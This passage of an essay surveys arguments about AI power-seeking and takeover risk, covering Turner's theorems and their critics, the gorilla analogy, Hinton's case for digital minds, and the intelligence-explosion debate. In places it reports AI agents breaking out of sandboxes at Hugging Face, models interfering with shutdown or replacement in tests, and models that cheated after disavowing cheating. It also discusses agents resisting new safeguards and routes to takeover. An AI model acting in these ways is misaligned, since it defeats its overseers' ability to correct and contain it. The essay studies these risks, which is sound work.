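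Turner and colleagues proved a general form of this. Any reward function can be turned into others by shuffling which state gets which reward. If the options one action leads to include a copy of the options another leads to, at least as many of these shuffles favour the first action as favour the second. This is what they mean by "most reward functions". They define power as the average reward an agent could achieve from a state across a range of reward functions. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect ½ per step, while an agent free to settle in the better of two states can expect ⅔.

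They also applied the theory to Pac-Man. A player who dies reaches a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real score. Because this result doesn't assume any fear of death, it is a good answer to the objection that worrying about self-preservation in machines just projects a human instinct onto them.

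Turner and colleagues' theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can see completely. Real tasks are usually only partly visible and real systems are rarely optimal, but Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over. They conjectured, without proving it, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledged that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than picking them by shuffling.

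### What critics say the theorems leave out

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) begins by questioning Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to pursue power because it is useful. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To make the case for existential risk, he argues, its defenders must also show that AI agents are likely to pursue power, and to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control.

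He argues that the theorems don't establish that AI would cause a catastrophe. They suggest that an agent will tend to avoid shutdown, but an agent whose goal is to save the whales would avoid shutdown too. Concluding that a catastrophe would follow requires a further assumption about the agent's goals, which are in dispute.

He also offers a simple fix that casts doubt on the counting itself. He replaces the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave. In the example with 99 rooms, 200 dream states would beat the rooms in about two shuffles out of three, so most reward functions would now lead the agent into Dreamland. If a defender of the result accepts this, the danger has an easy solution. A defender could instead reply that a clever agent would see that all the dream states amount to the same thing. But then the number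 of states is a poor guide to what a clever agent will do, and the original result loses its force as well.

Thorstad's bank example depends on an agent having scruples, and Russell would say that a machine with one fixed objective has none. Thorstad thinks language models are different. Using a scenario of Russell's, he told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said no, for sensible moral reasons. But the models METR tested also disavowed cheating but still cheated, so GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence about how it would act.

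In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow starts from an assumption more favorable to those worried about AI risk, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires. He asks which choices become more likely than chance, and finds no general tendency toward survival, resources or self-improvement. An agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. He also doesn't accept that pursuing such things would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence, because a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, and by assumption nobody knows what it wants.

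He does find a tendency toward choices that lead to more choices later, much as Turner and colleagues did, but he shows that this can differ from self-preservation. In one example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to prefer it.

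Of the subgoals on Bostrom's list, keeping one's current desires matters most for LeCun's plan, and it holds up fairly well under Gallow's analysis. Suppose an agent can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. If the three possible outcomes (a with its old desires, b with its old desires, and a with the new ones) are equally likely to be its favourite, the agent keeps its old desires two times out of three. Gallow warns that this is only a bias in simple cases, far from a prediction that the agent will exterminate anyone, and he calls the convergence thesis as a whole "mostly false" with some grains of truth. Still, an agent that tends to keep its desires has some reason to resist people who want to add a new safeguard term.

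Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is a little more favorable to the thesis. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may not help much with prediction, because it isn't always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they bring.

Gallow reasons about goals picked without regard to what anyone intended, as do Turner and colleagues. Training is nothing like a random draw, but it doesn't reliably instill the intended goal either. We can't tell from the mathematics where between these extremes a real system will fall.

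### Since 2025

LeCun's remark that essentially no AI system was autonomous was fair in 2019 but is no longer true. Companies now deploy language models as agents that plan and act for hours. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of their score, though nobody had asked them to pursue it that way. In tests staged by researchers, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down or replace them. It is now hard to maintain that such behaviour happens only in a fantasy world.

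These tests are less decisive about the coffee argument itself. A model that sabotages its shutdown might have worked out that it can't finish the task if it is turned off, but it might also be copying the many stories about rebellious robots in its training text, or treating "finish the task" as a more important instruction than "allow shutdown". If it has misunderstood which instruction takes priority, clearer instructions may be enough to fix the problem, but if it is protecting its goal, they might only teach it to be more careful about when it resists.

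LeCun's side can fairly point out that people regained control in these cases and could retrain the models afterwards. But in the coffee example, whether a machine prevents interference depends on how hard that is. It is still hard for today's systems, so their failures to keep people out don't show what a much more capable system would do.

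## The gorilla analogy and the advantages of digital minds

Nobody can yet test how well a much more capable system could keep people from interfering with it, so those who worry about this often use gorillas as a precedent. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide.

Russell named this the gorilla problem in *Human Compatible*. In a passage reproduced in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*, he writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally started the line that led to humans around ten million years ago. He expects that gorillas, if asked, would take a very negative view of the result, because their species has "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". He asks whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with substantially more intelligent machines.

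In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell set out the reasoning in three steps:

1. Our intelligence gives us power over the world and over other species.
2. We will build systems with superhuman intelligence.
3. So we face the problem of keeping power, forever, over entities far more powerful than we are.

He thought Turing had something like this in mind when he told a Manchester audience in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

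Russell concludes only that there is a problem to solve. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* gives a stronger version, in which humans lose control over the future once a cognitively superior "species" appears, and the future loses most of its value. It also quotes two remarks from 2015 about how this might happen. Bostrom asked why chimpanzees hadn't flicked humanity's off switch, and answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them. Altman wrote that two species will come into conflict if both want the same thing and only one can have it.

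*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records a version of this worry that doesn't use an animal analogy. In this version, a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest its decisions.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a reason to find LeCun's comparison with jet airliners too reassuring. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he wrote that the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown "remains passive". Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup, whereas a strategic system that sought power and had slipped out of control would try to evade efforts to contain it.

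### The wish to dominate

LeCun's main objection, which he and Zador made in Scientific American, is that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. They compared intelligence to horns, which help an animal survive but don't make it want power. They wrote that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. They added that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. More recently, Shibu (2025), in *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’*, reported LeCun's view that humans will have a boss-staff relationship with AI even if it becomes superintelligent.

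The gorilla analogy is about how one species treats another. Elephants are good evidence that clever animals need not dominate each other, but friendly relations within a herd are little evidence of how elephants treat other species. People also didn't gain power over gorillas by wishing to rule them. In AI Impacts' version of the analogy, when people and animals want the same land, people tend to get it.

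*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes this point with two other species. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Hunters exterminated the sea mink without intending to. On this view, the danger from a much more intelligent machine is its indifference to humans.

This answers the claim that a machine would need to want power for its own sake, but it doesn't show that a machine would want anything that brings it into conflict with people. The hunters wanted minks, and farmers want land, so Altman's "if" still needs support. Those who accept the analogy usually support it with the argument about instrumental subgoals.

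Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes LeCun as saying that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in "are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky and badly designed. LeCun concludes that such incidents are "totally preventable". Russell could accept LeCun's description of the agents and draw the opposite conclusion, because he worries about machines doing what people asked.

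Others dispute LeCun's claim that AI escapes natural selection. As Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* describes, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition among corporations and militaries amounts to natural selection, which would lead AI systems to become selfish and seek dominance. In *the selfish machine*, a writer on biological and cultural evolution says this prediction alarmed him enough that he and the philosopher Simon Friederich wrote a paper-length response to see if they could disprove it.

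Selection doesn't always produce selfishness. Over many generations, people turned wolves into dogs by breeding the animals that suited them. Companies that keep the AI systems their customers like may also get something more like a dog. But the comparison holds only if the people choosing can tell a helpful system from one that merely appears helpful.

### Smarter on which scale?

Another objection is that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank a machine above a person. Russell replied in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article taken from his book. He wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. Russell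 called this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees.

But Russell agrees with Kelly's premise. In 2022 he wrote that AI abilities vary so much that a single scale is "completely inapplicable". For example, a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but has no memory. He therefore did not expect AI to exceed human intelligence at a single moment. His own second step refers to "superhuman intelligence", so that phrase needs a definition.

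Carlsmith compares judging intelligence to judging houses, which also differ in many ways, though a mansion can still be preferable to a shack. He then replaces general intelligence with a list of tasks that give people power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military, or political strategy. He says a system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks like these.

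His list also deals with AI Impacts' example of the calculator, which is far better than people at sums but dominates nobody, because arithmetic alone doesn't bring much power. But focusing on particular tasks somewhat weakens the comparison with gorillas, because people surpass gorillas at every task on the list. An AI system could be superhuman at engineering and poor at politics, and no pair of species shows what would happen then.

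Michael Jordan, a prominent machine learning researcher at Berkeley and in Paris, objects to the word "superintelligence." He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that it is a science-fiction term, though not an absurd concept, and that such talk becomes very harmful when it dominates public debate. Replacing the word with a list of tasks would address part of his objection.

### What gave humans control

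Even if AI becomes smarter in every way that matters, the analogy works only if intelligence is the reason humans control gorillas. Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to the argument, calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight". Across most of the animal kingdom, being smarter doesn't seem to bring control. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and AI Impacts makes the same point with elephants and beetles.

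Humans may be the exception because they accumulate culture. Each generation inherits tools, techniques and institutions and improves on them. Carlsmith notes that a single human without education or equipment would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. On this account, a very intelligent machine might also be helpless on its own.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because an AI system need not start from nothing. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and Carlsmith notes that artificial agents could also form groups and build technology. If humans got their power from shared knowledge, it matters how well machines can share knowledge, a question Hinton answers.

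AI Impacts also observes that a large difference in power doesn't always end in extinction. Powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. But colonizers did destroy some peoples, even though both sides were human, with roughly equal abilities. Survival under someone else's control is also little reassurance if existential risk includes a permanent loss of control.

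Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that people will control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. People choose the data and the training methods, and they can test a system before giving it any power. He adds that whether this control will be enough is a separate question, and that comparisons between evolution and machine learning are "somewhat sobering".

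The analogy supports a fairly small conclusion. A physically stronger species really did lose control of its future to a smarter one, without any plan on either side. That is enough to refute the view that such a thing is impossible, or that physical strength would prevent it. But it is only one case, and we can't infer from it how likely this is to happen with machines, when it would happen, or what the machines would want.

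In 2024 Carlsmith said he likes to use the gorilla analogy when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. But he based his own estimate on a chain of six premises, including that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that are still attractive to deploy. In 2021 he put the risk of this kind of AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

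### Mortal computation

Hinton's argument is about hardware. It depends on software being separate from the machine running it, which programmers take for granted. A program copied onto another computer will do the same thing, because manufacturers make digital chips precise enough to give identical results.

That precision takes a lot of energy, and in a 2022 paper Hinton considered giving it up. Engineers could build very low-power analog hardware, in which each device has its own physical quirks, and use a learning method that exploits those quirks without needing a good model of them. What one device learned would be useless in any other. Hinton called this mortal computation, and he explained the name in the abstract of a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*: "When the hardware dies, so does the learned knowledge."

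A person's knowledge depends on the strengths of connections between particular neurons, and nobody else has the same neurons, so a teacher can't hand over connection strengths. The student has to imitate what the teacher says and does, gradually adjusting their own connections until they get similar results. Hinton describes a similar process between two analog computers, with the younger one mimicking the outputs of the older, and remarks that "education is a slow and painful process".

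A digital model is immortal in the sense that people can store its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, and run it on new machines after the old ones fail. The disadvantage is the electricity it uses. According to Carlsmith, a brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than the machines that train a large language model.

### How copies pool what they learn

Because many machines can run the same model, copies of it can learn from different data at the same time:

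1. Engineers load identical copies of the model onto many machines and give each copy a different share of the training data.
2. Each copy works out how it would change every weight to do better on its own share.
3. The machines exchange these proposed changes and average them, weight by weight.
4. Every copy applies the average, so all the copies are identical again.

Take two copies and just two weights. Copy A reads French novels, and copy B reads chemistry papers.

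| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| Change proposed by A | +0.040 | 0 |
| Change proposed by B | 0 | −0.020 |
| Average change | +0.020 | −0.010 |
| Both copies afterwards | 0.520 | 0.290 |

Copy A has never been trained on a chemistry paper, but its second weight has changed because of one. If the shares are equal in size and the copies average after every step, the result is the same, apart from rounding, as training one model on both shares in that step. If the copies train separately for longer before averaging, the match is only approximate, and averaging may work badly if they drift too far apart.

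Averaging the weights of digital copies works because each weight has the same job in every copy, so an improvement found by one copy makes sense in the others. Two people's neurons don't correspond in this way, so averaging the connections in their brains would be meaningless even if it were possible.

Hinton describes thousands of identical agents looking at thousands of datasets and sharing what they learn. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

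### The bandwidth calculation

A rough calculation shows how much faster this is than talking. Suppose a model has 10¹² weights, which is a trillion, and the machines send each proposed change as a 16-bit number. One exchange is then

10¹² × 16 = 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

Speech carries about 39 bits a second, by a common estimate. Sending one exchange at that rate would take

1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 39 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹ seconds,

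or about 13,000 years. A link carrying 100 gigabits a second, which is not unusual in a data centre, would need 160 seconds. Training repeats the exchange many times.

But a bit isn't a unit of useful knowledge. Many of the changes are tiny or noisy, and engineers can often compress them heavily with little loss. A speaker, by contrast, chooses what to say and relies on what the listener already knows, so a short sentence can save someone years of trial and error. Nobody has a good figure for how far the raw count overstates what the copies learn, but it is easy to see what various guesses would imply:

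| Share of the bits that are useful | Time by speech | Time over the fast link |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 13,000 years | 160 seconds |
| One in a thousand | 13 years | 0.16 seconds |
| One in a million | about 5 days | less than a thousandth of a second |

The link is about 2.6 billion times faster in every row. But if only one bit in a million matters, a teacher could pass on the content of one exchange in about a working month rather than 13,000 years. People also share knowledge in ways other than conversation, and one book can teach a million readers. So the 13,000-year figure reflects the speed of the channel but is a poor measure of the gap in learning.

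Carlsmith, drawing on Bostrom, lists other advantages of digital hardware. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at some hundreds of metres a second, about a million times slower than light in an optical link. These ratios suggest that the brain is far from any physical limit, but they don't mean that a machine thinks a million times faster, because a clock tick and a neuron firing don't do the same amount of computation.

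### What researchers recognize, and what is missing

To accept the gorilla analogy, a machine learning researcher has to take a view on why one primate came to dominate another, which is a question for biologists and anthropologists. Pooling knowledge by averaging, by contrast, is part of the researcher's own job. Anyone who has trained a model across several processors has probably used some version of the four steps above, and has copied a finished model onto another machine without thinking it remarkable. Hinton asks these researchers to notice that their own brains can do neither. His argument also doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence.

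This may be why the argument had some influence on people who had ignored more philosophical ones. Hinton and Bengio both later mentioned it when explaining why they changed their minds.

These facts alone don't establish Hinton's conclusion that digital computation "may soon be much more intelligent than us". Russell pointed out in 2022 that language systems processed thousands of times more text than any human has ever read, yet their understanding was brittle and often "parrot-like". A machine that needs thousands of lifetimes of reading to match one well-read person has an enormous advantage in bandwidth and uses much of it to make up for inefficient learning. Newer models are far less brittle, but the point about efficiency still applies. Companies also usually fix a model's weights before releasing it, so copies talking to customers don't automatically share what they learn with each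 other, though the company may train a later version on some of those conversations.

Hinton makes clear in his abstract that the hardware argument does not show what the machines would try to do. He agrees with part of LeCun's objection, writing that digital intelligences did not evolve and so should be less susceptible to religion and wars. But he warns that if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably could not stop it, so the most urgent research question is how to ensure that it never wants to.

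Hinton goes further when he guesses at the outcome. University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* quotes him telling an audience in October 2023 that "they will take over" and that he hoped he was wrong. Jennifer Nagel, a philosopher at the university, wondered whether future AI might find people interesting enough to take their side. A calculation about bandwidth can't settle that question. In an interview with the university, Hinton said that people might be able to keep smarter systems benevolent, but that they might not.

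LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, argued in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that machines will be much easier to control than people, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly. Copying strengthens his case, since a company that corrects one model can install the correction in every copy within hours. But if training leaves a flaw in a model's objective, every copy has that flaw, and testing one copy against another won't reveal it.

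## Fast takeoff, self-improving AI and nanotechnology

LeCun's plan to fix machines as problems appear only works if people have time to notice what went wrong in one generation of AI before the next arrives. People who expect a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI in days to months, think there may not be enough time.

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, supplied the core of their argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes the passage.

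This loop, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up the next, is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who popularized the term, argued in 2008 that the decisive part could take weeks or hours. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the skilled effort going into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. People supply the effort at first, but once the system supplies most of it, every gain adds to the effort behind the next one.

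Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong, because improvements can get harder to find as machines get better at designing their successors. Suppose the first machine takes 12 months to design its successor. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before, any number of generations will take less than 24 months in total, which would be an explosion. If the easy improvements run out and each generation takes 20% longer than the last, the first five generations take about seven and a half years and progress keeps slowing, so there is no explosion even though machines are still designing better machines.

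### The nanotechnology story

Early writers on AI takeover had to explain how software without a body could overpower people who control factories and armies. They often used nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of things atom by atom, which the engineer Eric Drexler had popularized in 1986. In the usual story, a superintelligent program works out how to make molecular machines, gets people to build the first ones, and then no longer needs people. Yudkowsky told a version in 2008, and Bostrom's book has another.

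Nanotechnology also shortened the story, since the AI didn't have to spend decades building an industry. But it made the argument depend on disputed chemistry. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, had publicly argued that the atom-placing machines Drexler proposed could not work. Machine learning researchers couldn't settle the dispute themselves, and to accept the story they had to take the improbable side of it.

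Defenders say the story is only an example, and that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play. This is a fair reply. If a story has five steps and a reader gives each one a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the whole story has about a 3% chance. The chance that at least one of three unrelated stories like this comes true is about 9%, so rejecting one of them shouldn't settle the question. But most readers heard one story with a lot of detail, and each detail was another thing to doubt.

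### Chollet's objection and the experience of slow progress

The best-known objection to an intelligence explosion from inside the field came from François Chollet, who created the popular neural network library Keras. In a 2017 essay, he argued that intelligence is always tied to a situation. He wrote that a brain works together with a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone gains little. He also observed that none of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed a mind greater than their own.

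He also argued that self-improving systems already exist and don't improve explosively. Science, for example, produces instruments and theories that help scientists do more science, and there are far more scientists than there used to be. Yet in his judgment science advances at a roughly steady pace, because each gain runs into a new bottleneck.

The first argument has the same weakness as the point about culture in the gorilla debate, since language models learn from human writing. The second has held up better, and it matches researchers' own experience. Most of their ideas fail, and those that succeed often need more computing hardware, or compute, than earlier ones did. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Sixteen doubted explosive growth on technical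 grounds, and limited compute came up in 11 interviews.

Some of the resistance was social. One participant said that an academic who raises these themes risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although the same ideas circulate freely in Silicon Valley. Another said that academics can't talk about them for fear of losing funding.

### Christiano removes the jump

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, offered a version in 2018 that didn't need a sudden leap. Before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at research, he reasoned, somebody will build one that is slightly worse, and people will already be using it for everything it can do. The world would therefore change a lot before the most powerful systems arrived. He called this a slow takeoff and defined it as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The world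 economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling it in four would take about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than the world economy has ever grown.

He still reached a worrying conclusion. In 2019 he described how people might gradually lose control by handing more and more decisions to systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, until nobody can easily correct the systems.

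Christiano's version should appeal more to machine learning researchers than Yudkowsky's, because they see systems get a little better each year. It also deals with an objection that one of the laboratory scientists made to Field and colleagues. He complained about "an all or nothing view", in which self-improvement is not happening today and one day somebody gets it working, when to him it seemed "much more gradual". Gradual self-improvement is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's takeoff, but Christiano's already assumes it.

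Slow takeoff describes the order of events, not how soon they will happen. According to the blogger thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano predicted in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid very soon and that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause.

### The letter and the paper of 2026

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* asked only for a way to slow AI development if that became necessary, so company employees could sign it without believing in a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

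*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) uses the old phrase "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, but not LeCun. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder, are also authors. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

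Chan and colleagues consider better software running on existing hardware, as Forethought, a research nonprofit, had done before them. This avoids the objection sceptics used to raise, that a machine couldn't improve itself quickly because new chip factories take years to build. An improved system can be used for further research immediately.

They also estimate how large an AI workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, per day. In one test, models used about 5 × 10⁵ tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could produce 20 million researcher-days of work per day, while a leading company employs a few thousand researchers. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it applies only if AI reaches expert level without costing more to run than it does today.

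Whether such a workforce would cause an explosion depends on Bostrom's fraction, and here the mathematics has improved since Good. Let A be the quality of the software and E the research effort. Chan and colleagues assume that

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where λ measures how much extra effort helps and β how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is larger than 1. Put roughly, r is the number of times the software doubles in quality when the research effort doubles. The steady scientific progress that Chollet pointed to doesn't settle the question, because a growing effort could produce a steady pace with r on either side of 1.

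They get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 by averaging estimates from the history of three areas of AI research. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. The first row below shows their result, and the other rows use the same β with a smaller λ.

| λ | r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Nine doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.39 | 76% as long | 17 months |
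| 1.01 | 1.00 | equally long | 40 months |
| 0.80 | 0.79 | 116% as long | 78 months |

In the first row, progress after nine doublings is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. That figure made the headlines. In the last row, progress has slowed to about a quarter of today's pace.

The historical estimates don't firmly rule out the last row, because the plausible range for r extends below 1 in two of the three areas, and in one it runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues name several reasons why their r might be wrong. The estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may credit researchers with gains that came from hardware, but they also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. If experiments must grow along with the largest models, the limited data suggest that software alone can't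 produce an explosion. The formula also breaks down if extended far enough, since in the first row an infinite number of doublings would fit into 19 months.

Chan and colleagues say that AI has not yet raised research productivity enough to start an intelligence explosion. They treat an explosion as possible, whereas Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" happen, and they name four obstacles: diminishing returns, limited compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow steps such as training runs, which can last three months or more. Nanotechnology, which earlier arguments treated as a danger, appears among their possible benefits in the form of atom-by-atom manufacturing. The dangers they describe are mostly familiar ones, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses. Their example of AI escaping human control is the Hugging Face break-in, which had already happened.

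### The companies' figures and the sceptics' reply

Chan and colleagues could also cite numbers that nobody had in 2014. Anthropic reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues add that months-long research projects might be automated by mid-2028 if the length of the tasks AI can handle keeps doubling about every three months. Readers of other texts have complained about this kind of extrapolation.

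Writing code is only part of research, and a company about to sell shares has reasons to publish impressive figures, so outside measurement is more useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation with access to internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Staff using the best internal model thought that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are even roughly right, most of that gain does not carry over into faster model improvement.

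Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said of the speed-up that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

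Sceptics also cite data. In September, the futurist Naam (2026) wrote in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that he saw no acceleration yet. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam argues that OpenAI's own data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that diminishing returns mean faster progress will need exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

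METR's report, published after Naam's post, addresses part of it by including unreleased models that he couldn't have seen, but not his point about money. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but companies also use compute for experiments and for running AI researchers. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's gains to rising spending on compute.

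### Evidence, wording or speakers

By 2025 many researchers were at least willing to discuss self-improving AI. Twenty of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and only two clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement. According to the Future of Life Institute's reading of a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, 53% gave an intelligence explosion at least an even chance.

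The interview figures overstate the shift. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and 25 accepted. They found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, some from a training programme in AI safety. People who find the subject silly are also unlikely to agree to an hour-long interview about it.

The term "intelligence explosion" seems to matter less than one might expect. Only two participants disliked it, and 22 authors put it in a title. The claims made under that name have changed, though. The modern version includes obstacles and error ranges, and it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability or on molecular machines. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, written for general readers, similarly sets aside *The Terminator* as science fiction but keeps the underlying mechanism.

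The speakers are more eminent than before, but Hinton and Bengio had already changed their minds in 2023, so their names on the paper aren't evidence that it persuaded them. Their names may make it easier for others to speak, since a young academic who feared being called a crackpot can now point to Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. Company authors may put off readers who already suspect salesmanship. Salvaggio calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom".

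In a post on 3 October, Hinton wrote that the idea of self-improving AI is old, but that only recent developments have led many leading researchers to think it could happen soon, as reported by 董 in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. METR's report moved some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He was already worried, so the report changed his timeline but not his view of the danger.

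The 2025 interviews suggest that exposure to the evidence affects researchers' views. Laboratory staff mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One laboratory scientist attributed this to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". But people who already expect automated research are also more likely to take jobs at these laboratories, where leaders encourage talk of it, so daily contact with the systems may explain only part of the gap.

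It is unclear whether academic sceptics have changed their views since October. Several academics had already put their names to the September paper, including Dawn Song of Berkeley and Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia. The loudest reactions to METR's report came from forecasters, bloggers and company staff. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026), written in late November by a philosopher outside the field, says it would be wrong to dismiss the believers as charlatans, and distinguishes their view of where AI is heading from their view of how fast and how far it will go.

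More data may not persuade the sceptics. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that experts disagree on whether progress will accelerate or level off, and warned that new measurements may not settle the question because the two sides make different assumptions about how research works. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck can attribute Anthropic's 1.9 to spending, while someone who thinks r is above 1 can interpret it as the start of a self-improvement loop.

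## Describing the danger without malice or consciousness

A researcher can expect AI to improve itself within a few years and still see nothing to fear, if the only danger they can picture is a machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers. Films have made that picture familiar, and people who train neural networks tend to find it silly. People who worry about existential risk have therefore tried to describe the danger without malice or consciousness, as a system that is very good at getting results but whose goal leaves out something people care about.

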